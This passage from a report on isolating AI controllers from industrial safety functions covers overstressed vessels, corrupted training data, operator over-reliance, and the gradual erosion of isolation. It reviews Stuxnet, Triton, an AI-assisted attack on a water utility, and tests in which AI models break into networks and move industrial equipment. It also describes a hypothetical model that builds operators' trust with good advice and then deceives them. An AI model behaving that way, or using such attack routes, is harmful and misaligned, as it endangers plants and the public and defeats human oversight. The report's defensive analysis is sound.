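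If the vessel cracks after 20,000 swings between 70 and 90 °C, and each day's batch causes one swing, it lasts about 55 years. Even under the rate limit described earlier, which makes a full swing take 200 minutes, the AI could cause 7.2 swings a day, and the vessel would last only about 7.6 years. Every setpoint would be within the limits, no temperature alarm would sound, and the cut-off would never act. If the owner has scheduled the first inspection for cracks in year ten, the vessel will probably leak before then.

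The owner could have the controller count the swings and allow only two full ones a day, which would extend the vessel's life to about 27 years. The AI could still make small adjustments, which usually cause far less wear. But a counter protects only against wear that an engineer has thought of. It wouldn't help if holding the vessel at 90 °C for weeks slowly ruined a seal.

### False data

An AI can also request a harmful temperature because its data are wrong. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's work on system safety to AI. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller, human or automatic, relies on an inaccurate model of the process it controls.

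Suppose the vessel's thermometer read 6 °C too high for a year, so the best batches were recorded at 88 °C but actually made at 82 °C. A technician then replaced the thermometer, but nobody corrected the archive. An AI trained on that archive requests 88 °C, and the controller accepts the request because it is below 90 °C. The vessel now actually reaches 88 °C, the temperature at which some ingredients start to give off their own heat. The cut-off has its own accurate thermometer, but it does nothing until 110 °C, and by then shutting off the steam may not stop the heating.

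An attacker could do the same thing deliberately by altering the archive, without ever reaching the vessel or the AI's computer.

CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. This could reveal a thermometer that is currently giving wrong readings. It is less useful against old errors in the training data, which somebody has to trace and remove from the archive. CISA also notes that rare safety-related events are hard to capture in the data, so even an accurate archive may contain few examples of the conditions that matter most.

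Separation can add a risk, because many separated designs copy plant data to an AI elsewhere. CISA warns that attackers can use such collections of data to plan more targeted damage. The owner therefore has to protect the copy even if nothing can travel from it back to the plant.

### Advice that overburdens a reactor

An AI with no connection to the controls can still make a plant more dangerous. In the turbine example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI's advice to cut maintenance leads to needless turbine trips, and the reactor trips that follow place extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. A key principle of nuclear safety is that operators should not put undue stress on those systems.

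The regulators give this as an example of AI whose failure appears to have little or no direct effect on safety. They warn that existing engineering practices may not highlight such secondary effects.

The effect is also hard to notice, while the savings on maintenance appear in the first year's accounts. Suppose the turbine trips once a year on average and the cuts double that. Without the cuts, it would still trip two or more times in about one year out of four, so a year with two trips would not look unusual.

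If ten plants used the same AI, they might all cut the same tasks. The regulators note that this kind of common-cause failure could occur where several reactor sites use the same AI for more safety-critical work. But the ten plants could also discover the problem sooner by pooling their records. Together they would expect ten trips a year, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in a single year only about once in 300 years.

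### How well do people check an AI's advice?

When an operator has to approve everything an AI recommends, the plant depends on how well the operator judges those recommendations. The evidence from control rooms is still limited.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people deal with problems in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI's recommendations and some without. Those with the AI worked faster and more accurately, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. During a critical alarm, those with the AI looked more at its suggestion than at the written procedure. The abstract reports better situational awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) with the AI, but the detailed results suggest it was lower, and Abbas and colleagues warn of possible over-reliance.

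The US nuclear regulator has tested conventional automation in a simulated reactor control room. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that participants' dependence on automation in monitoring tasks rose from 41% to 52% when the workload increased. They suggest that the automation's occasional failures did little to reduce trust, but the evidence for this is weak because the automation failed under both of the workloads they compared. The experiment also had only 29 participants, and they were novices, so licensed operators might behave differently.

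The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how wrong advice affects radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

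A plant owner should therefore be careful about how much protection to claim for human approval. HSE's assumption that an operator fails one time in ten applies to responding to alarms, and judging advice may be much harder. If the vessel's AI made ten bad recommendations a week and the operator accepted them at the rate the most experienced radiologists went wrong, five or six would reach the vessel. A bad temperature may be easier to spot than a misread mammogram, but the owner would need evidence of that.

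A short trial may understate how much people over-rely on AI recommendations. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that this over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread over a long period. People could often rely on the AI appropriately for easy decisions but became much more over-reliant for difficult ones, where a plant most needs somebody to catch mistakes.

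Researchers at Ohio State University want organisations to evaluate people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). The vessel's owner could do this in a simulator by mixing bad recommendations with good ones and counting how many the operators accept. The owner could also have operators write down the temperature they would choose before they see the AI's choice.

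Telling operators to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. According to Leveson, operator error is a product of the environment people work in. Dobbe describes a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. US investigators found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on its automation. An operator who has to review 48 recommendations in a shift, on top of other work, is in a similar position.

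### When the plant needs the AI

Unplugging a misbehaving AI contains the harm only if the plant can run without it. The vessel's temperature controller can hold its last setpoint until an operator chooses another, but if the AI has chosen every setpoint for five years, the people who knew how to choose them may have left or be out of practice. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

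On 10 November, the security training company SANS (2026) presented its latest industrial security survey, which gives some evidence of how ready plants are to run by hand. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed thought their sites could keep critical processes running safely by hand beyond 48 hours. Another 34% rated their sites as partly able to, and 40% said they did not know.

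The 15% figure probably understates how many plants could cope without their AI, because the question was about losing the central control system, which is much worse. A plant that unplugs its AI normally still has its conventional controllers. The 40% who did not know may be more relevant. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 29% of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

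Senior executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey, where every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Hinton cautions that the questions in the two surveys differed and that SANS does not say how many leaders responded. Despite this confidence, only 58% of the leaders' programmes required the plant managers and frontline operators who would have to run the plant to attend incident drills.

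An owner whose AI runs in a supplier's data centre may have excellent physical separation and still depend on that supplier to keep the plant profitable. This dependence can be hard to escape. In one survey, 58% of respondents said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% said they could continue indefinitely.

A valuable AI is also harder to switch off on suspicion. Suppose an investigation would take two weeks and the accident the owner fears would cost $1 million. If the AI earns the plant $200 a day, switching it off for two weeks costs $2,800, which is worthwhile once the chance of the accident exceeds 0.28%. If the AI earns $2,000 a day, the chance has to exceed 2.8%. The owner could reduce this cost by running the vessel without the AI for one shift a month, which would keep the operators in practice and show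 what the plant actually loses when the AI is off.

### A model with aims of its own

So far the harm within the limits, the bad advice and the dependence have all been accidental. A model pursuing its own aims could use them on purpose. Separate hardware would still leave it fewer ways to act, which is why the table entry is "reduced". But anyone relying on isolation also has to show that the AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through the channels it is allowed to use, which are the setpoints and advice.

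In the radiology experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough for the radiologists to go on to accept many wrong ones. Such a model could similarly give good advice for months, until the operators had largely stopped checking, and then give bad advice once. The months of good advice would also make the plant more dependent on the model and the owner slower to switch it off.

The defences that work best against such a model do not depend on anyone noticing its intentions. The swing counter limits wear whether the AI is saving energy or trying to crack the vessel. A rule that the owner ignores all AI advice about the cut-off also works whatever the AI's motive.

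### When every part works

Suppose the plant has ten such vessels, all using ingredients that give off heat, and one cooling-water pump that can serve six vessels at a time. For years, operators started the batches one after another because each needed their attention, so no more than four vessels ever needed cooling at the same time. Nobody wrote down the limit of six. The owner adds an AI that sends setpoints to all ten vessels. When the energy price rises, the AI lowers all ten setpoints at once.

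Every setpoint is permitted, and every temperature controller correctly opens its cooling valve. The pump runs at full capacity but can't supply enough water for ten vessels, so some of the batches keep heating themselves. At 110 °C their cut-offs shut off the steam, which has no effect because the steam was already off.

No part has failed, so a calculation that multiplies failure rates would miss this accident. This is what Leveson means when she says high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that would lead to an accident under worst-case conditions. Here the hazard is that more than six vessels need cooling at once, and nobody would find it by inspecting the AI, a controller or the pump separately.

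Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The AI in this example can affect the process but lacks the other three. Its goal covers cost but not the cooling limit, it receives no reading of the water pressure, and its training data include no day when all ten vessels needed cooling.

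Separation alone would not fix any of this, and a badly designed interface could make it worse. For example, an owner who wants to send the AI as little data as possible might leave out the water pressure. Strict limits on the commands entering the plant and looser limits on the readings leaving it usually work better, provided the owner can protect those readings.

The owner also has to identify the conditions that the whole plant must satisfy and make a person or system responsible for enforcing each one. A simple supervisory controller that receives data from all ten vessels could delay a batch whenever six others might need cooling. This controller could run on separate hardware, as the cut-offs do, but the owner could not have discovered the need for it through any amount of separation.

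The system-safety view is compatible with protective hardware. Dobbe argues that designers should expect AI models to fail and should scrutinise the measures that take effect when they do. The weakness of the system-safety view is that nobody can be sure a list of hazards is complete. For example, an unwritten limit on a shared pump is easy to overlook. The owner should therefore also fit protection that does not depend on knowing the cause, such as a relief valve on each vessel that opens when the pressure gets too high.

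## How do network links and shared software undo the separation?

Network links undo separation by giving an AI new routes to the plant's controllers, and shared software undoes it by making machines in separate cabinets fail in the same way. Owners usually lose separation unintentionally, as their staff make a series of sensible changes over several years that each remove part of the protection in the original design.

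### Six reasonable changes

In this invented example, the vessel's plant starts with the AI and the cut-off separated. The AI runs on its own server, and a single cable to the temperature controller carries only setpoints. Once a week, a technician brings the server a disk of batch records. The cut-off has its own controller, thermometer and steam valve, and no network connection. Only two engineers can change its 110 °C limit, and they must use a workstation connected only to the cut-off.

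In the first year, the owner connects the AI's server to the plant's archive to give the AI live data. A diode would be safest, but the archive's software needs replies, so a contractor opens a two-way connection through the firewall. The archive also has a link to the temperature controller, which checks the signature on each setpoint but not on commands that change its program. Such gaps are normal, as most OT networks run without authentication, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). An AI that gained control of the archive could now reprogram the temperature controller, so the control boundary is gone. The operators notice only that the setpoints have improved. Somebody would have to compare the firewall's rules with the original design to spot the problem.

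In the second year, the AI's supplier asks to tune the model from its own office, and the owner gives it remote access. On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, a contractor who connects to one piece of equipment can also reach all the others, according to NCSC. The control boundary is now open to the supplier's staff and to anyone who steals their passwords. The IT department can see the account but may not know what it can reach. The owner meant the access to last for a three-month trial, but such arrangements tend to stay in place. SANS reported in 2025 that industrial networks still depended on connections that nobody had designed to be permanent.

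The company then moves every workstation to one login service, so that departing employees lose all their access at once. The cut-off's workstation now needs a network connection to reach the service, and anyone who controls the service can create an account with permission to change the cut-off's limit. The move therefore removes the safety boundary, and nobody at the vessel would notice, because the login screen looks the same. The service's administrators might spot an odd new account, but they may not know what a cut-off is.

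In the fourth year, security staff find the plant's computers badly behind on patches and set up one server to update them all. Because the server can install software, it is a powerful route into every machine it updates. It also puts the same new code on both sides of the safety boundary on the same night. Maintenance staff would notice an update that crashed the cut-off's workstation. If an update made the workstation save the wrong limit, they might not find out until the next test of the cut-off.

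When the old industrial computers wear out, the IT department replaces them with virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers that share a few large servers. The temperature controller and the cut-off's workstation then run on the same hardware as the AI, with only a software partition between them. *CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's guide to isolating vital systems, says that physical separation rules out shared switches, routers and computers, so this arrangement would not qualify. The staff who run the servers know about the change, but an inspector who relies on the drawings will not, because they still show three separate computers.

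Finally, the cut-off's controller fails, and its replacement has a built-in AI that predicts valve wear and needs the manufacturer's online service. The safety function now contains an AI, but nobody thinks of it as an AI controller. CISA warns that when vendors are not transparent, owners may be unable to see which functions make outside connections. The technician who has to arrange the internet connection is the person most likely to notice the change.

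After six years, the cut-off still has its own controller, thermometer and valve. But at first only two engineers could change its limit, and now so can, say, five login administrators, three people who run the update server, four who run the virtual machines, and an unknown number at the manufacturer. Each year's reviewers compared the plant with how it was the year before and found one small difference.

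### Coupling without a path

These changes couple the two sides of the plant in two ways. Machines have network coupling if data can travel from one to another, and software coupling if they depend on the same code, credentials, libraries or model. The AI's data feed creates network coupling, while the update server creates both kinds.

If the owner cuts every cable and switches off every radio, network coupling ends but software coupling remains. Suppose the AI's server and the cut-off's controller use the same library to date their log entries, and the library crashes on 29 February. Both machines will stop at midnight, even if no message has passed between them. Separate hardware keeps a worn part in one machine from stopping the other, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in software that both machines run.

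Shared credentials pose a different danger, which appears only when the machines are connected. If the AI's server and the cut-off's workstation have the same password, an AI that finds it in a configuration file can't use it on the workstation while there is no network path between them. It can once a technician connects the two machines, even if only for an hour to copy a file.

A shared model is the hardest kind of software coupling to spot. An owner might buy an AI monitor from a second supplier and run it on a separate computer to check the first AI's setpoints. If both suppliers started from the same underlying model, or trained on the same archive containing a thermometer error, the monitor may approve the mistakes it is meant to catch. The purchase records would not reveal this overlap, because they would list two suppliers, two products and two computers.

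### One model at many sites

Shared software can also connect plants hundreds of kilometres apart. Suppose a water company uses AI at 40 pump stations, each with a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year, and customers keep their water unless more than three stations fail.

If the failures are independent, the chance that *k* stations fail in a year is:

*P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁴⁰⁻ᵏ*

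Here *C(40, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* stations out of 40. The chances of zero to three failures add up to about 99.93%, so four or more stations fail in the same year only about once in 1,500 years. Even then, the failures would probably come months apart.

Now suppose all 40 stations run the same model, and the 1% is the yearly chance that something triggers a flaw in it at every station at once. The company would still average 0.4 station failures a year, but all 40 stations would fail together, and customers would lose their water about once a century. Each station's safety record would look the same in both cases, so a regulator who assessed the stations one at a time would miss the difference.

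This argument rests on arithmetic rather than a documented accident, and real plants fall between the two cases. Stations have different pumps and data, so a flaw may affect only some of them. The company could install each new version at three stations and wait a month before updating the rest. That would catch many bad updates, but not a flaw triggered by something that affects all the stations at once, such as a heatwave or a change in the format of electricity prices. To guard against such flaws, the company needs conventional control at every station, or different models at different stations.

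Organisations with several sites need more than an isolation plan for each one. NCSC tells them to also plan for the compromise of one crucial component that could let an attacker move across all the sites.

### How common is the erosion?

In September 2026, the security company Forescout published *What 47,700 Segments Reveal About Network Segmentation*, which sorted more than 2.5 million devices at 209 organisations into four categories: office IT, OT, medical devices, and other connected devices such as cameras. Among the network segments that contained at least one OT device, 13% contained only OT devices. Kovacs (2026) reported this figure under the headline *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, but Forescout measured only whether OT devices shared a segment with other categories of device, which is narrower than isolation.

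三村 (2026) warns in *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク*, a Japanese security news article, that this does not make the other 87% defenceless. Forescout counted the kinds of device in each segment and did not test whether firewalls, access rules or login controls worked. A segment with twenty controllers and one well-guarded office computer therefore counts as mixed, while one with only controllers counts as pure OT even if its firewall lets everything through.

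The figure is also a poor measure of software coupling. A segment containing only the vessel's temperature controller could count among the 13% even if the controller took its updates from the same server as the AI. The study is a single snapshot, so it can't show how many mixed segments used to be pure. 三村 also notes that Forescout's public summary omits the regions, the number of organisations in each industry and the dates of data collection.

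Muncaster (2026) reports in *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* that nearly half of the network segments with operational technology or medical devices also contained office IT and other connected devices. Cameras typically shared a segment with workstations and servers.

Other measurements suggest that many owners do not know what is connected to their networks. In November 2026, Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices Connected to Critical Infrastructure Networks* reported an analysis of over 45 million devices at 30,000 sites. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists some of the consumer devices found, which also included Roku television sticks. Consumer devices made up at most about 0.2% of the total, and some were on hospital or commercial networks. But plants' network diagrams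 probably do not include devices such as game consoles.

*Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset. Forescout and Claroty both sell products that find connected devices, so they benefit from alarming results, but the survey still suggests that at many plants nobody would notice a new link to an AI.

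### Restore isolation or check every request?

Some security specialists want owners to restore isolation. Others think it can't be restored and want systems to check every request, wherever it comes from.

*CI Fortify*, which CISA (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate released with the FBI and international partners on 28 July, makes the strongest case for isolation. The guide distinguishes separation, having infrastructure of one's own, from isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A disconnected workstation on its own hardware is not fully isolated if it needs the company's login service. The agencies tell operators to remove such dependencies, including shared virtual machines, storage, backups and time services. They accept virtual networks, which are software-defined divisions of shared network equipment, only as a temporary measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA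 Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the worst case behind CISA's wider campaign, in which operators cannot trust the internet, telephone networks or their suppliers, and intruders are already inside the plant's network.

The alternative is zero trust, in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the plant's network. If an engineer tries to reprogram the vessel's temperature controller from a laptop, a gateway checks who is using the laptop, whether it is a known device and whether that person has permission to make the change today. CISA published its zero trust guide for OT on 29 April 2026 with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. The guide says that defences at the network's edge are no longer sufficient, and advises against buying equipment that relies on an air gap or segmentation alone, because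 the isolation may not be real.

Old equipment causes trouble for both approaches. A twenty-year-old controller usually can't check anybody's identity, so the owner has to put a gateway in front of it. The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, so an AI whose server is on the controller's side can bypass it. CISA concedes that applying all of office-style zero trust to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. Scanning a network to find its devices can knock old ones offline, and overly strict checks could lock out an operator during an emergency. The guide therefore requires emergency accounts, which would also be useful to an intruder.

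Zero trust can even add software coupling. If the AI's server and the cut-off's workstation both depend on one central service that decides what everyone may do, they are coupled just as they would be by a shared login service. CISA tries to prevent this by telling owners not to connect office and plant login systems directly, and to design each zone to run with little outside help.

Isolation protects old equipment that lacks its own defences, but makes it harder to maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems fall behind on patches and that staff have to carry data in on removable media, which may be infected. The machines that scan those media may also lack updates. A water company with distant pump stations may have to use a telephone company's lines, in which case the guide accepts strong encryption by a dedicated device.

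Restoring lost segmentation is hard even on ordinary company networks. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) repeats the company's finding from the previous year that 79% of security professionals called segmentation a top priority, but only 33% had fully implemented both its broad and fine-grained forms. For the new edition, Cisco commissioned a survey about 400 failed projects. NCSC regards segmentation as a temporary measure for obsolete equipment and wants a timetable for replacing that equipment.

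The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. CISA put its name to both guides within three months of each other, and its zero trust guide calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT. The vessel's owner could use both approaches. The cut-off works without any outside service, so it should always be isolated. The AI and the temperature controller have to exchange data, so the owner should have every request between them checked and keep the ability to unplug the AI.

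### Finding the erosion

An inventory of connections is the obvious place to start, but it should come from observed traffic and firewall settings as well as from drawings. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that appears on no diagram. Listening passively is safer for old devices than scanning, but it misses links that are idle at the time. If the AI's supplier connects at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance of catching it in *t* days of listening is:

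*1 − e^(−t/90)*

Two weeks of listening would catch the supplier only 14% of the time, and six months would catch it about 86% of the time. For each connection, the owner should record who is responsible for it, what it carries and why the plant needs it. A connection that nobody can explain is a good candidate for removal.

A monthly shift without the AI keeps the operators in practice and can reveal hidden dependencies. Unplugging only the AI's server may miss some of them, because the temperature controller might still depend on the login service or the virtual machines that were installed with the AI. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since a test of only some may miss dependencies. A computer that gets a temporary network address from an office server might keep working for eight days after losing contact, so an eight-hour test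 would not reveal that dependency. While the systems are apart, staff can also try to reach the cut-off's workstation from the AI's server, and if they succeed, the isolation has failed.

Neither check reliably finds shared code or a shared model. To find those, somebody has to list what each side depends on and look for matches. After the six changes, the vessel's list might include:

| Item | AI's side | Cut-off's side | Possible remedy |
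|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Company login service | Company login service | Local accounts for the cut-off's workstation |
| Updates | Common update server | Common update server | Install the cut-off's updates by hand after testing them |
| Computer | Shared virtual machines | Workstation on the same servers | Give the workstation its own hardware again |
| Date library | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | Remove dates from the cut-off's controller |
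| Model | Setpoint model | Valve-wear model of unknown origin | Switch off the valve-wear model |

Suppliers have to provide much of this information. CISA advises owners to ask for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and for details of where the product's AI models come from and where they run. Older products rarely have such a list, so some rows will stay blank. The owner should treat a blank row as a possible match, especially if it concerns the cut-off.

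These checks work best before a change is made, while it is still easy to refuse. NCSC wants the business case for every new connection to state whether the connection will make the plant dependent on outside services and harder to isolate. The vessel's reviewers should answer that question by comparing the proposed plant with the original design rather than with last year's plant.

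## How has separation held up in real attacks and in tests with AI?

Attackers have repeatedly crossed the network boundaries around industrial plants, and AI models now cross similar boundaries in tests within minutes or hours. There is much less evidence about safety functions on separate hardware. In the most informative case, a 2017 attack, intruders reached a plant's safety controllers, but the controllers shut the plant down and nobody was harmed.

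### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, but Stuxnet reached them, probably on removable drives that staff or contractors carried into the plant. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

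The air gap failed because people still had to move files across it. The vessel's original design had a similar weakness, since a technician brought the AI's server a disk of batch records every week. If the technician reuses the disk for the next week's records, it can carry software from the server back to the plant. Using a new disk each week would prevent this.

The boundaries inside the plant failed too. Ralph Langner, an industrial security specialist who analysed Stuxnet's code, found that one version attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. That system had its own controllers, but Stuxnet could reprogram them as well. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant, in late 2009 and early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, considered Stuxnet a plausible cause.

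The operators had no reason to doubt their screens, because the false readings came from the controllers. A gauge they could read without a computer in between might have exposed the attack much earlier.

### Triton

The 2017 attack, on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, is a better test of the safety boundary. The plant's safety functions ran on controllers separate from the ordinary control system. Intruders moved through the network to a workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers, and used it to install malware now known as Triton. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal.

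The intrusion shut the plant down twice, in June and August. The safety controllers had redundant processors that checked each other, and when a check failed, the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. The owner lost production, but there was no explosion or toxic release. After the June shutdown, staff restarted the plant without finding the intruders, who then had about two more months to work.

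The network boundary failed in this case, but the controllers' self-checks worked. A third barrier, a physical key switch on the controllers, could have blocked changes to their programs, but the plant had left it in the position that allows changes.

This was hardly a success for separation, since the plant shut down because the intruders made a mistake. With better software, they might have disabled the protection unnoticed and then caused the emergency it was meant to prevent. Multiplying the failure rates of the control system and the safety function doesn't give the chance of both failing in such an attack, because the attacker can make them fail together.

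The vessel's owner can apply this lesson at little cost. A cut-off made of relays has no program for an intruder to rewrite. If the cut-off uses a programmable controller, the owner can turn the key switch to the locked position and keep the key in a safe. An AI that had stolen an engineer's password still could not change the 110 °C limit, provided the switch blocks changes to limits as well as to programs.

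### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of the public water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which serves roughly five million people. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attack was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The industrial security company Dragos and another firm, Gambit Security, analysed the intrusion. They found that the intruder had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the utility's systems and build tools, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

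Claude did most of the technical work. While exploring the office network, it picked out a gateway that manages industrial equipment as a valuable target. The intruder then tried to log in to the gateway. VPN Central reports in *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* that these attempts failed and that Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the operational technology.

The intruder therefore got through the boundary around the office network but not the one between the office and the plant, where the gateway's login stopped them. The gateway could receive login attempts from the office side, so there was a network path to it, and a weaker password might have let the intruder through. The harm would then have depended on what the gateway could command and on any safety functions behind it. The case provides no evidence about either, because the intruder never got that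 far.

According to Dragos's analysis, the AI made known methods of attacking industrial equipment faster and easier to apply, but did not invent any new ones. That still matters for separation, because some plants benefit from their attackers' ignorance. Owners can no longer count on an intruder who knows only office computers to overlook an industrial gateway or fail to understand what it does.

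Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that even a failed attack might disrupt industrial systems, because they can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. No such disruption seems to have happened in Monterrey.

Three attacks cannot show how often separation works, because investigations are rarely published when a boundary stops an intruder early, and some successful intrusions remain undiscovered. In a test, researchers decide in advance what counts as crossing the boundary and can count both failures and successes.

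### Tests on office networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well AI models can attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

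GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing one to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. If *p* is its true success rate, the chance of a perfect record is *p*¹². Setting that chance to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for failure-free testing, gives:

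*p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78*

The record is therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was still difficult. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build it and that AISI expected it to resist for some time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

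Zero Energy simulated the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed. Zero Energy did not test plant controls, so it provides no direct evidence about a physically separate safety function.

*The Offensive Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes another test on an office network. Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack the network, which had intrusion-detection sensors, and scored them using its logs. All but one of the models got in. Four gained administrator control of the whole network in at least some conditions, but only Claude Mythos did so when it started from outside without a stolen login.

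A model's score when tested alone may understate the danger. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, rivalled Claude Mythos when it ran inside software that gave it tools, memory and feedback. An owner who chooses a modest model for a plant because it did badly in such a test should also ask what software surrounds it.

These tests matter to a plant mainly when its protection depends on the office network. The vessel's protection became dependent on it once the cut-off's workstation used the company's login service, because an attacker with administrator control of the office network could then have changed the cut-off's limit.

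### Tests on industrial systems

AISI also has a range that simulates an industrial control system, called Cooling Tower. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. That may sound reassuring, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be:

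*1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%*

In practice the attempts would not be independent. A model that misunderstands a system once may misunderstand it again, and each failed attempt gives the plant's staff another chance to notice. AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. Cooling Tower is therefore better evidence of what a model can do to an unattended control system than of what it could do to a well-guarded plant.

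The security company Frenos tested only the planning of attacks. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to reach particular goals. Sabin reports that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models produced them in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos did not name the models. A plan that succeeded in the test may still fail at a real plant, because it may not account for a locked key switch or a missing cable.

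In October 2026, Booz Allen let AI models act in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised point at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They had not seen the systems before, and they adapted when something blocked them. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) reports that they also manipulated physical equipment.

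This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on a network boundary to contain a capable AI. The boundary failed, and the models could then make equipment move. The headline results don't show whether a safety function on separate hardware would have limited that movement. The 16-minute result also doesn't indicate how long the vessel's cut-off would last.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's security services for industrial systems and its laboratory in Virginia. According to ExecutiveBiz, alongside its August report the company launched a product that lures attacking AI towards decoys, and called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they are ready for AI attacks. Operators facing such a deadline would probably buy more security services.

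Booz Allen's commercial interest is a good reason for somebody with nothing to sell to repeat the industrial test, but not a reason to dismiss it. AISI is a government body, and its results on office networks support the same conclusion. Its industrial range was a simulation, though, so the evidence that AI models can quickly move real equipment depends much more on Booz Allen's test.

### An AI that is already inside

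In all these attacks and tests, the attacker had to reach systems it was not supposed to control, whereas an AI controller starts with permission to influence the plant.

The cases provide almost no evidence about an AI that simply fails. An AI can spoil a batch with a permitted setpoint without crossing any boundary, so a record of stopping hackers doesn't show that the limits on setpoints are right.

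The tests' relevance to a hostile AI depends on what kind of system it is. If the vessel's AI is a small model that turns batch data into one number, it cannot explore a network or write software, so the main danger is that somebody else takes over its server. If the owner uses a language-model agent that can run programs, it may have many of the skills that the tests measured. The head start in Zero Energy is then less of an objection, because an AI controller legitimately begins with some access.

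An AI's skill at attacking networks is also less useful if its server has only the single-byte link suggested earlier, because that link gives the AI very little to attack. The Booz Allen result is much more relevant if the server has an ordinary two-way connection to the plant's archive, as it did after the first of the six changes.

The speed of these attacks weakens any plan that relies on staff to notice trouble and unplug the AI. Suppose an operator checks the network alerts once an hour, and a hostile AI starts at a random moment. The chance that a check falls within the next 16 minutes is:

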